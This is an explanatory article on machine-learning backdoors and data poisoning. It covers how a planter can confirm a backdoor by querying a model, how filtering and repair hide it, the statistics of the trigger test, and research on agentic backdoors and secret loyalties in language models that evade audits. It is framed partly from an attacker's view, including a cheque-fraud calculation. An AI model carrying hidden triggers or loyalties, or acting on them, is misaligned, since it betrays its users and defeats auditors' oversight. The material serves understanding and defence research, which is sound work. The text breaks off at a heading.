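# How an attacker checks that a model backdoor is present, and how a provider's processing can hide it

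## What a backdoor is and who controls what

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour planted in a machine-learning model by someone who wants it to appear only when the input contains a trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a prompt. The planted behaviour can be anything from a wrong label to a command that an AI agent runs on somebody's computer.

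Ordinary use doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, even to the person who planted it. But the planter, unlike everyone else, knows the trigger. They can therefore run a trigger test, which means sending the model inputs that contain the trigger and counting how often it returns the planted answer. How much the test reveals depends on what the planter controls and on what the provider (the company or body that trains the model, serves it, or both) does to the data and queries.

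### One contributor among many

Suppose a provider wants a program that reads handwritten digits. The program uses a model, a function that takes an image and returns a label from 0 to 9. The model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm goes through many images with known labels (the training data) and adjusts the weights in small steps until the model's answers mostly match the labels. Collecting good training data takes a lot of work, so the provider accepts images from many contributors.

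One of them adds a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of some of their images and changes the label on each of those to 7, whatever digit it shows. This is poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model learns something the data's supplier chose. The pixel pattern is the trigger and the label 7 is the target output. If the poisoning works, the model classifies an ordinary 3 as a 3 and a 3 with the pattern as a 7. This can happen even when the training algorithm works correctly, because training picks up whatever regularities predict the labels, and in the poisoned images the pattern predicts the label perfectly.

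A trigger rule, the function that decides which inputs count as triggered, makes this exact. Write $T(x) = 1$ if image $x$ has the pattern in its corner and $T(x) = 0$ if it does not, and let $f$ be the model that the provider would have got from honest data. The contributor is hoping for a model $g$ with

$$g(x) = 7 \text{ if } T(x) = 1, \qquad g(x) = f(x) \text{ if } T(x) = 0.$$

Real backdoored models only approximate $g$, and the rule can depend on more than whether the pattern is present. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, for work on detection methods. Some had global triggers, which work on any image, and others had class-conditional triggers, which work only on images of one class. A class-conditional trigger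 might make the model classify 3s as 7s but have no effect on 4s, so a tester who sent only triggered 4s would wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

The TrojAI software documentation adds two practical conditions. The trigger must be rare in normal operation, because otherwise the backdoor activates during testing and users become suspicious. Whoever plants the backdoor should also be able to produce the trigger at will, or at least know when it will occur. For example, a pattern in an image corner that is otherwise always black meets both conditions.

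### BadNets and the two numbers

The digit example closely resembles the experiment that started the field, reported by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) in *BadNets*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, credits *BadNets* with the first backdoor poisoning attack. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) arrived at the idea at about the same time in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Gu and colleagues first imagined attaching a second network to an ordinary digit-reading network. The second network would look only for the trigger, and an added layer would override the first network's answer whenever the trigger appeared. A customer who had specified the model's architecture would notice the extra parts, so the attacker has to produce the same behaviour through the weights alone, which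 Gu and colleagues did by poisoning the training data.

In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues reported fuller results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one experiment, the backdoor was designed to raise the label of any triggered digit by one, so that a 3 would be read as a 4. The network without the backdoor misread 0.50% of clean images, and the backdoored one misread 0.48%. On triggered images, the backdoored network failed to give the planted label 0.56% of the time. The team also tested all 90 ways of turning one particular digit into another, and the failure rate was never above 0.09%. In a traffic-sign experiment, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

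Researchers still measure backdoors with the two numbers used in those experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. The planted rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, gives the same two measures. A planter wants both to be high, and Chen and colleagues give above 90% as an example of a high planted rate.

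Some papers also check precision, meaning whether the backdoor responds only to its intended trigger. Chen and colleagues tried wrong triggers, which ideally never produce the target label. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on language models, using phrases that resemble the trigger. A backdoor in a digit classifier that responded to any bright smudge would have a good planted rate, but people who didn't know the trigger would keep activating it.

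An ordinary accuracy test measures only clean accuracy. The provider sets some images aside before training and scores the finished model on them. None of those images has the pattern, so the test compares $g$ with the correct labels only on inputs where $g$ and $f$ agree. A bigger test set doesn't help reveal the backdoor, because it only makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise. Even if a test set of 10,000 images contained one triggered image, the score would change by at most 0.01 percentage points.

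Guessing the trigger is not much better, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and there are more than 15 billion ways to choose four of them. More sophisticated searches work backwards from the model to a likely trigger, but they can raise false alarms. Reese and colleagues explain that a network that keeps misreading some category may have a trojan or may just be badly trained, and that these false alarms troubled the detection teams throughout the programme.

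The digit classifier is a toy example that helps show how the parts fit together, but it is a poor guide to how well any particular defence works on a large modern model. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested over 73% of defences on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and that several defences did noticeably worse on harder data.

### What the planter can see afterwards

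Published attacks differ considerably in what they let the planter control, but the trigger test depends more on what the planter can observe once the model exists.

In *BadNets*, the trainer plants the backdoor. A customer sends the trainer an architecture and a data set, gets weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on held-out images reaches some threshold. Because the trainer holds the weights, they can privately test any number of triggered inputs and, if the backdoor works too rarely, retrain the model before anyone else sees it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder can poison as much of the data as they like, whereas an outside contributor has to stay inconspicuous, and most research on outside contributors assumes they poison 5% of the data or less.

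Someone who can edit a model's stored weights is in nearly the same position as someone who trained it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a method, Lazarus, that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. In one demonstration, a change of date could trigger an agent to download and run an attacker's code. The attacker needs write access to the weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the method in a real attack.

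An attacker's private test shows only whether the backdoor works in the weights at that time, and later retraining can change the result. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model that recognized US road signs and, as an unsuspecting customer might, retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean images correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones. The backdoor survived, but as a 13-point drop in accuracy, whereas the US models had misread more than 90% of triggered stop signs.

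The contributor in the digit example has much less information because they never see the weights. Once the provider opens the finished model to users, the contributor has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) studies this arrangement for a benign purpose. Users mark some of their own images with a private pixel pattern, relabel them, and later query the provider's model to check whether it still reflects data they asked the provider to delete. The paper assumes that the provider cannot tell which user sent a query. Otherwise, the provider could give different answers to a user who was checking for deletion than to everyone else.

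Some services answer a black-box query with only a label, while others add a confidence score. "Black-box" can also describe what the planter knows when poisoning the data. Chen and colleagues use "black-box poisoning" to mean that the planter knows nothing about the model's architecture while preparing the data, but the term doesn't specify what the planter can see later.

Among attackers who plant a backdoor, the trigger test matters most to a contributor with black-box access. A trainer can look at the weights instead, but the contributor has no other way to check that the backdoor is present. Every query the contributor sends and every answer it gets back passes through the provider's systems.

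Some contributors can see neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Chen and colleagues consider an insider in this position who slips images into the training set of a face-recognition system. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, less than 0.01%, were enough for a trigger such as a pair of glasses to produce the attacker's chosen result more than 90% of the time. If the system guards a building, the insider may have no chance to test the backdoor before putting on the glasses and trying to get in.

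A planter who puts text on the public web gets even less feedback, because they cannot tell whether anyone collected it or which model was trained on it. The attack can still work. Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

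An attacker's access can change. Someone who planted text on the web gains black-box access when a provider releases a public chatbot that uses a model trained on that text. Having no view of the model's behavior may also be less common than it seems among attackers who intend to use their backdoors. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. An attacker who can get an input containing the trigger to the model can often see some of the response.

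### From contributed image to answered query

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, draw the route from gathered data to tested model and mark where an attacker can get in and where a defender can act. For a model that answers queries from the public, it helps to cut the route more finely and to carry it on to the answer:

```
once per model:   collection → filtering → training → repair → release
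for every query:  query screening → model → answer screening
```

A provider can spend days on the upper row, but anything in the lower row has to keep pace with live traffic. The description of each stage below uses the digit contributor's images as the test case.

1. Collection: the provider gathers data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, separate outsiders who leave corrupted data on the web for crawlers to find from those who send it straight to whoever is assembling the data set. The digit contributor sends it straight in.
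2. Filtering: the provider looks for samples that differ from the rest and discards them. If it catches every relabelled image, no backdoor forms. NIST observes that this goes better when the poisoned share is fairly large.
3. Training: the algorithm sets the weights. Some providers may use a training method that limits how far a small group of samples can pull the result.
4. Repair: the provider inspects the finished model and tries to remove any backdoor, for instance by deleting suspicious neurons or by training further on clean data. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act on a model after training. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.
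5. Release: the provider opens the model to users. Only now can the contributor run a trigger test.
6. Query screening: the provider may reject an incoming image or alter it before the model receives it. Altering a query so that any trigger in it stops working is input purification. A little blur, say, might smear the pixel pattern beyond recognition and leave the digit perfectly legible.
7. Model: the weights turn whatever image arrives into a label.
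8. Answer screening: the provider checks the label before sending it, and may withhold it, replace it or strip out the confidence score.

The contributor knows what data they sent in and what answers come back, but little about the stages between. Suppose they submit an image of a 3 with the pattern and get back the answer 3. They can't tell from this answer whether the filter threw out the poisoned images months ago, a repair removed the backdoor just before release, or the backdoor is still in the weights and fully working but query screening blurs the pattern out of every image before the model receives it.

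## Why a planter needs to test a backdoor

Suppose a bank uses the provider's digit reader on handwritten cheques. The contributor who sent in the poisoned images plans to deposit a cheque for \$100 with the pixel pattern printed in the corner of the box that holds the 1, hoping the bank will credit \$700. If the backdoor doesn't work, the bank will read the cheque correctly and the odd marks may make a clerk suspicious.

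### The case for trying the trigger first

The contributor doesn't know whether the provider used the poisoned images, whether the model learned anything from them, or whether later training erased it. The contributor could find out by paying in the cheque, but a failure could waste the opportunity and expose them. The trigger should work on any image that the trigger rule covers, so the contributor can instead draw a few 1s on scrap paper, add the pattern and send them to the program. A failed test loses the contributor very little, and if the program reads the 1s as 7s, it will probably misread the cheque too.

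A simple calculation shows what the trial is worth. Let $\pi$ be the planter's probability that the model contains a working backdoor, $G$ the gain from using one that works, and $L$ the loss from trying to use one that doesn't. Without a test, the planter can go ahead, which is worth $\pi G - (1-\pi)L$ on average, or stay at home, which is worth nothing. With a test that never errs, they go ahead only when the backdoor is there, which is worth $\pi G$. The value of the test is the difference between $\pi G$ and the better of the two untested options:

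$$V = \pi G - \max\bigl(0,\ \pi G - (1-\pi)L\bigr) = \min\bigl(\pi G,\ (1-\pi)L\bigr).$$

The planter should test if $V$ outweighs the downsides of testing, including the risk that the triggered queries give them away. Real tests sometimes err, so they are worth somewhat less than $V$.

Suppose the contributor estimates a 30% chance ($\pi = 0.3$) that the backdoor is in the model and working, and would lose \$1,000 if caught. Presenting the cheque without testing would lose \$520 on average, so a sensible contributor wouldn't do it. With the test, they would expect to make \$180. A provider might therefore care whether the test works, because a contributor who can't test would leave even a working backdoor unused.

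### Poisoning that has no trigger

Some poisoning is only meant to make a model worse, and its effect is much harder to check from outside. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models. They trained a poisoned model and a clean one with the same architecture, amount of text and training schedule, and compared the two on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text. If $P$ stands for perplexity, the damage is

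$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1.$$

A contributor might be able to estimate the top of that fraction from outside, but the bottom depends on a model that nobody has trained. The damage is also hard to predict. Halder and colleagues found that $\Delta$ roughly follows $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, but $C$ and $a$ both change with model size and training length. They also proved that $a$ would generally be 2 in an idealised, smooth version of training, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage, but the exponents they measured in real models were not whole numbers.

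With a backdoor, by contrast, the planter can send the same image to the same model with and without the pattern. If the model labels a 1 correctly without the pattern but as a 7 with it, the planter can recognize the error without comparing the result to a clean model's.

Poisoning can also target one chosen input, such as a particular photograph that the planter wants the model to mislabel, with no pattern added. The planter can test this directly by submitting that photograph, but can't test a harmless substitute first, because the poison should leave the model's answers to all other photographs unchanged. If the photograph doesn't exist yet, for example because a security camera will take it next week, the planter can't run the test at all. Even if they can run it, a wrong label might be an ordinary mistake. Repeating the query adds no evidence if the model always gives the same answer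 to the same input, whereas someone testing a trigger can put it on hundreds of different images.

### How uncertain planting is

The value of the test depends heavily on $\pi$, the chance that planting the backdoor succeeds, which ranged from close to zero to above 90% in recent experiments on language models.

Most text that an outsider plants on the web may never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages, using stored copies of the pages to avoid touching live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text-extraction software kept 72% of the comments the researchers inserted, and the filters of one openly published data pipeline let through 5.5% of those. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training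 data, or about 1 in 750. Someone who posts on a huge scale could still get a lot of text in, and the odds would be different for a provider with different filters.

Even if the text gets in, the model may not learn from it. The best evidence on this comes from Souly and colleagues, whose 250-document result came from 72 models. They pretrained the models from scratch (pretraining is the long first phase of training, on general text) at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained every combination with three different random seeds.

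Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and its score was the rise in perplexity when the trigger was present. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size.

This result removes one source of uncertainty for a planter, who may know how many documents they planted but not how much other text the provider used. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, where the number of poisoned examples needed changed little as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. That number did depend on other things the planter can't see, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with a learning rate one-sixteenth as high, the number of poisoned examples needed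 for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

Finally, the planter doesn't know whether the backdoor will survive further training. Providers post-train a pretrained model to turn it into an assistant or an agent, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess survival through a realistic version of this process. In a small simulation of safety training, they took models with a backdoor that made them switch from English to German, and trained them to reply in English even to German questions. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor more slowly. Three versions that all started near 100% weakened at different speeds, and the team had too few cases to explain why.

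*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether backdoors survive post-training. It cites the earlier study as showing that they do, but that study reports the opposite. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three models, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that contained a company's name, and another was a rare string of symbols. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the chance on a single try is lower.

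| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are averages over three training runs, and results varied widely by chance. One of the runs behind the 10.5% figure reached 20.0%, although it differed from the others only in its random seed. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as had been enough for gibberish, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model. Success was low straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format. The backdoor emerged only after fine-tuning taught them that format, so a planter who tested the model before fine-tuning could easily have concluded that the poison had failed.

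These results are hard to extrapolate to the much larger models that companies sell. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with a poison that had no trigger and made models prefer one company to its rival. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, while their largest, with 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. Both trends may be real, because the two teams planted very different behaviours.

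### When a planter can do without the test

Still, the test is not essential for every planter. In the formula, $V$ is zero when $\pi$ is 0 or 1, or when $L$ is 0, and some real planters are close to one of these cases.

Someone who trained the model can rely on their private tests until another developer trains it further. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built backdoors into coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and each backdoor worked 100% of the time before hand-over. The team then fine-tuned the models on harmless coding tasks, as a customer might, and the success rates fell to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. A further round of reinforcement learning, in which the models were rewarded for solving tasks, changed these figures by no more than one percentage point. A trainer who hands over a model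 and wants to use the backdoor later is therefore almost as uncertain as a contributor, and has to test it again through the customer's system.

If a failed attempt would do the planter little harm, they can test the backdoor by using it in a real attack. The contributor with the cheque can't do this, but an attacker who targets agents may be able to. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent in general use encounters the trigger over many turns and many users, and that the attacker needs only one success. With the file-path trigger, the attacker doesn't have to send anything, because users mention such paths in their own requests.

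A planter with no access to the model can't test the backdoor before using it. They should go ahead only if $\pi G$ exceeds $(1-\pi)L$, which means $\pi$ must be greater than $L/(G+L)$. For the cheque, that threshold is 62.5%, and only an optimistic reading of the evidence on survival would put $\pi$ that high. The same calculation applies to the insider who has to put on the glasses and walk up to the door, probably with a larger $L$.

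### Secret loyalties

Unlike the planter of an ordinary backdoor, the planter of a secret loyalty may have neither a trigger they can produce at will nor a target output they can recognise. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, uses the term for a model that advances the interests of a specific actor, such as a hostile state or a company executive, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, separates loyalties that a password switches on from loyalties that are always active. A planter can check for the password kind much as they would for an ordinary backdoor, although a hidden goal can affect the model's behaviour in many ways, so there may be no single output to look for.

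If a backdoor has no password, one query reveals very little about whether it is present. Someone who has tried to make an assistant favour a certain software company might ask it which accounting package to buy. If it recommends a competitor, the planting may have failed, or the model may have held back because the sale was too small to be worth the risk of looking biased. If it recommends the company, a model without the backdoor might have done the same.

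Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran into both problems with a fairly simple loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models of three sizes to favour one politician, but only with users who expressed certain extreme views. The models acted loyally in about 70% of test conversations written to meet that condition. The researchers then gave an automated tester the politician and the condition, both of which a planter would know, and had it hold 20 conversations with each model. The smallest model showed the loyalty in 40% of them, but a copy without this training gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

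Comparing outputs within one model helped. When Lamerton and Roger replaced the politician's name with other names, the medium-sized model showed the behaviour 4% to 8% of the time, against 18% with the right name. Swapping the name serves roughly the same purpose as removing the pattern does for the digit reader, but the planter needs many queries to be sure of such a small gap.

How much a planter would need such a test depends on how reliably they could plant a loyalty, and researchers disagree about that. Some expect planting one to be hard, because the model has to pursue a goal in situations its training never covered, which is much more to learn than a fixed response to a phrase. Others think a large model has already learned who the actor is, what they want and how a covert supporter would behave, so a small amount of data could be enough to bring out that behaviour.

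The measurements so far suggest that a loyalty is hard to plant. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger worked 100% of the time after 896 training examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70%. But many of those 60,000 taught the model when not to act on the loyalty, and a cruder loyalty might need fewer. It is also unclear whether a fixed number of examples would be enough regardless of the size of the training set, as it apparently is for simple backdoors. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that success in planting a favourable attitude depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger kept the number roughly constant, cut the share from 12.5% to about 3%, and saw no clear trend. If the share does matter, an outside contributor who doesn't know the size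 of the training set would have little idea of their chances.

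## The trigger test as a statistical test

Suppose the contributor with the altered cheque tries the trigger on five handwritten 1s, and the model reads three of them as 7s. The backdoor may be present but unreliable, or the model may just be misreading messy handwriting. To choose between these explanations, the contributor needs to know how likely three 7s out of five would be under each.

Sommer and colleagues developed this calculation for users who want to check whether a provider has deleted their data. An attacker can use the same calculation to check whether a backdoor is present.

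### Counting hits

A hit is a triggered input that returns the target output. The planted rate $p$ is the chance of a hit when the model has the backdoor, and the baseline rate $q$ is the chance when it doesn't. The tester sends $n$ triggered inputs and concludes that the backdoor is present if at least $c$ of them are hits. The test gives a false positive if a clean model produces at least $c$ hits by chance, and a false negative if a backdoored model produces fewer than $c$.

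Suppose the tester picks the images at random, and the answer to one has no effect on the answer to the next. Each query is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "hit" with probability $r$, where $r$ is $p$ or $q$ depending on the model. Any particular sequence of $k$ hits and $n-k$ misses has probability $r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$. The order doesn't matter to the tester, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible orders, so

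$$P(k \text{ hits}) = \binom{n}{k} r^k (1-r)^{n-k}.$$

This is the binomial distribution. The false-positive rate $\alpha$ adds up these probabilities for a clean model from the cut-off upwards, and the false-negative rate $\beta$ adds them up for a backdoored model below the cut-off:

$$\alpha = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

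Take $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.8$. With five queries, the possible cut-offs give these error rates:

| Hits needed out of 5 | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

The contributor's three 7s would therefore be fairly good evidence of a backdoor, since a clean model would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time. With five queries, though, changing the cut-off to reduce one error rate increases the other. More queries can reduce both. With 30 queries and a cut-off of 10, the false-positive rate is about 0.05% and the false-negative rate is about 4.5 in a billion.

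The number of queries needed depends mostly on the gap between $p$ and $q$, and grows roughly as the inverse square of that gap. With rates of 80% and 10%, three queries and a cut-off of two keep false positives below 3% and detect the backdoor 90% of the time. The gap in the name-swapping experiment on secret loyalties is much smaller, at 18% against at most 8%. Even a tester who knew that the baseline was exactly 8% would need about 60 conversations to keep false positives below 5% and detect the loyalty nearly 80% of the time.

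### The theorem

For someone checking a deletion request, a false positive means accusing an honest provider. Sommer and colleagues therefore fix the highest false-positive rate they are willing to accept, $\alpha$, and ask how much power is left. Their Theorem 1 answers this in one formula. In words, the tester uses the lowest cut-off at which a clean model gets enough hits no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, and the power is the chance that a backdoored model reaches the same cut-off. In symbols, it is easier to split the formula in two, with $c^*$ for the cut-off and $\rho$ for the power:

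$$c^* = \min\Bigl\{c : \sum_{j=c}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j} \le \alpha\Bigr\}, \qquad \rho = \sum_{j=c^*}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

The first sum is the chance that a clean model gets $c$ hits or more. If this chance is above $\alpha$, $c$ hits are too common in clean models to count as proof, and the cut-off has to be higher. The second sum is the chance that a backdoored model gets at least $c^*$ hits.

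A small error in the printed theorem makes the cut-off one hit too low. Its condition uses the chance of *more than* $c$ hits, when it should use the chance of at least $c$. In the handwriting experiment below, $q$ is 10.98%. With 30 queries and a 0.1% limit on false positives, the printed condition would give a cut-off of 9, which clean models would reach almost 0.4% of the time. The error rates that Sommer and colleagues report match a cut-off of 10, which keeps false positives within the limit.

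### Where the two rates come from

The tester needs values for $p$ and $q$ to use the formula. Sommer and colleagues suggest estimating $p$ soon after training, before the user asks for deletion, by sending triggered inputs and measuring the share of hits. If that share is no higher than chance, either the model didn't learn the backdoor or the provider never used the data.

A user can estimate $q$ in two ways. If the user can query the model before handing over any data, they can test the trigger then, because the model can't have learned it yet. Otherwise, they can invent a second pattern of the same kind, which the model was almost certainly never trained on, and add it to the test images. For the digit reader, the user could light up a different random set of pixels and count how many images the model classifies as 7s.

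Small samples make these estimates rough. The typical error in a measured rate is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, which is about 7 percentage points for a true rate of 80% and 30 queries. A tester who sends 30 images with an unseen pattern and gets no hits can be 95% confident only that $q$ is below about 10%. Sommer and colleagues recommend calculating the power pessimistically, with $q$ at the high end of the range consistent with the data and $p$ at the low end, so that the real power can only be higher than the calculated power.

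Another option is to compare triggered and untriggered inputs directly. *CBW* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that recognise people by their voices. The owner of a speech dataset marks it with audio triggers and later checks whether a company trained on it without permission. Even a clean system sometimes accepts a stranger's voice, so one accepted trigger doesn't prove that the company used the dataset. In each trial, Li and colleagues therefore play both the triggers and the voices of randomly chosen strangers to the same system, and they test whether the gap between the two acceptance rates is statistically significant. The system has to accept the triggers clearly more often than the strangers' voices, but not nearly every time.

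The simplest paired test doesn't need a value for $q$. The tester ignores pairs in which both inputs were hits or both were misses. If there is no backdoor and the control is fair, the hit in each remaining pair is equally likely to come from either input, so the chance that it comes from the input with the trigger in ten such pairs in a row is 1 in 1,024.

A user who tests before and after a deletion request knows from the first test how well the trigger worked. But an attacker running a first test can't measure $p$ separately, because the backdoor may not be there, and so doesn't know the false-negative rate. The attacker can still limit false positives by measuring $q$ with a control pattern.

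### What happened in the experiments

Sommer and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. *Athena*, the published version of the paper (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022), added a sixth. The researchers divided each dataset among 100 to 3,383 simulated users, 5% of whom took part in the checking. Each participant chose a private trigger (four pixels or spots for images, four words for text) and a target label at random, and marked half of their own data.

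To measure $q$, the team usually left a fifth of the users out of training. These users represented people whose data the provider had deleted, so their triggers should have had no effect. This required too much computation for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the team tested new triggers on the trained model. The last column of the table is calculated from $q$ for 30 queries and a false positive limit of 0.1%.

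| Dataset | Labels | $p$ | $q$ | Hits needed out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 95.60% | 10.98% | 10 |
| FEMNIST (digits, grouped by writer) | 10 | 99.98% | 8.48% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 10 | 95.67% | 7.75% | 9 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2 |
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 95.64% | 26.49% | 17 |
| 20News (newsgroup messages) | 20 | 75.43% | 4.54% | 7 |

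The calculated false-negative rate was below one in a billion on every dataset, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points. Membership inference, which uses the model's confidence to guess whether a particular item was in its training data, needs no marking. But at the same false-positive limit and with the same 30 queries, it missed 72% of undeleted data on 20News and at least 95% on the other datasets.

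The tiny error rates assume that every user's trigger works at exactly the average rate, but some triggers work much better or worse. When Sommer and colleagues took this variation into account, a single EMNIST user failed to detect undeleted data 2.1% of the time, and a single AG News user 8.1% of the time. More queries by the same user don't fix a poor trigger, but pooling results with users who have other triggers does help. With three users, the false-negative rate fell to 0.04% on AG News and below 0.001% on EMNIST.

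The test can also work when only one user in the system takes part. On EMNIST, when a single user marked 50 images, the planted rate $p$ was 48.3% and the false-negative rate was 3%. With 100 marked images, $p$ rose to 77.5% and the calculated false-negative rate fell to about 4 in 100 million.

#### A provider that fights back

A provider that wants to keep the data without getting caught could try to remove the backdoors. Sommer and colleagues simulated this with Neural Cleanse, a defence that looks for the smallest change to an input that pushes the model towards a given label. The defence treats that change as a reconstructed trigger, adds it to correctly labelled images, and briefly continues training the model on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

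On EMNIST, this cut $p$ from 95.6% to 66.6%, but the test requires only 10 hits in 30. If $q$ stays near 11%, a model with a planted rate of 66.6% falls short of that cut-off only about once in 20,000 tests. A defence could look quite successful by the usual measure, the drop in attack success rate, and still leave a backdoor that a tester could easily find.

*Athena* adds two more defences. On CIFAR-10, the planted rate was 95.7% without a defence and 75.9% with Neural Cleanse. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the model to imitate a copy tuned on clean data, reduced it to 74.9%. SPECTRE, which removes statistical outliers from the training data and trains the model again, reduced it the most, to 59.4%. Even with SPECTRE, the calculated false-negative rate at 30 queries was under 0.03%.

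SPECTRE usually caught 40% to 60% of the marked samples, so the team also simulated filters that catch more. Removing half of the marked samples barely affected the test, leaving $p$ at 80.6%. Removing 70% lowered $p$ to 25.2%, and a test with 30 queries then missed the backdoor about 80% of the time. This was partly due to the small number of queries, since 100 queries at the same average rates would detect the backdoor about nine times in ten. Removing 90% lowered $p$ to 10.1%, almost the same as the baseline.

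Some later work disputes what the test proves about deletion. *TAPE* (2025) argues that a provider's model can lose what it learned from the marked samples but keep what it learned from the user's genuine data. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that the test relies on answers from the provider being audited.

### Hits without a backdoor

#### Few labels

In the table, $q$ is close to one divided by the number of labels, probably because the test images came from every class. If a user's target label is 7 and the model ignores the trigger, it will still classify about a tenth of the images as 7, because about a tenth of them show a 7. Sommer and colleagues describe this value of $q$ as the accuracy of random guessing, but the model isn't guessing, since it classifies 99% of digits correctly.

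A tester can avoid most of these hits by leaving out inputs that already belong to the target class. The contributor with the cheque does this by drawing only 1s. The baseline is then the rate at which the model mistakes a 1 for a 7, which is probably well under 10%, so fewer hits are enough to show that something is wrong.

Having few labels can still cause trouble for the test, because a model with only two possible answers has just one way to be wrong. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched clean models for words that act like triggers. When a clean model called UniXcoder labelled code as defective or sound, renaming a variable to a specially chosen string changed 62% of answers in one direction and 74% in the other. The search looked for the most effective strings, so a trigger picked at random would normally do far less. The same search on another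 model, CodeT5, found strings that changed only 3% and 10% of answers.

#### Other people's triggers

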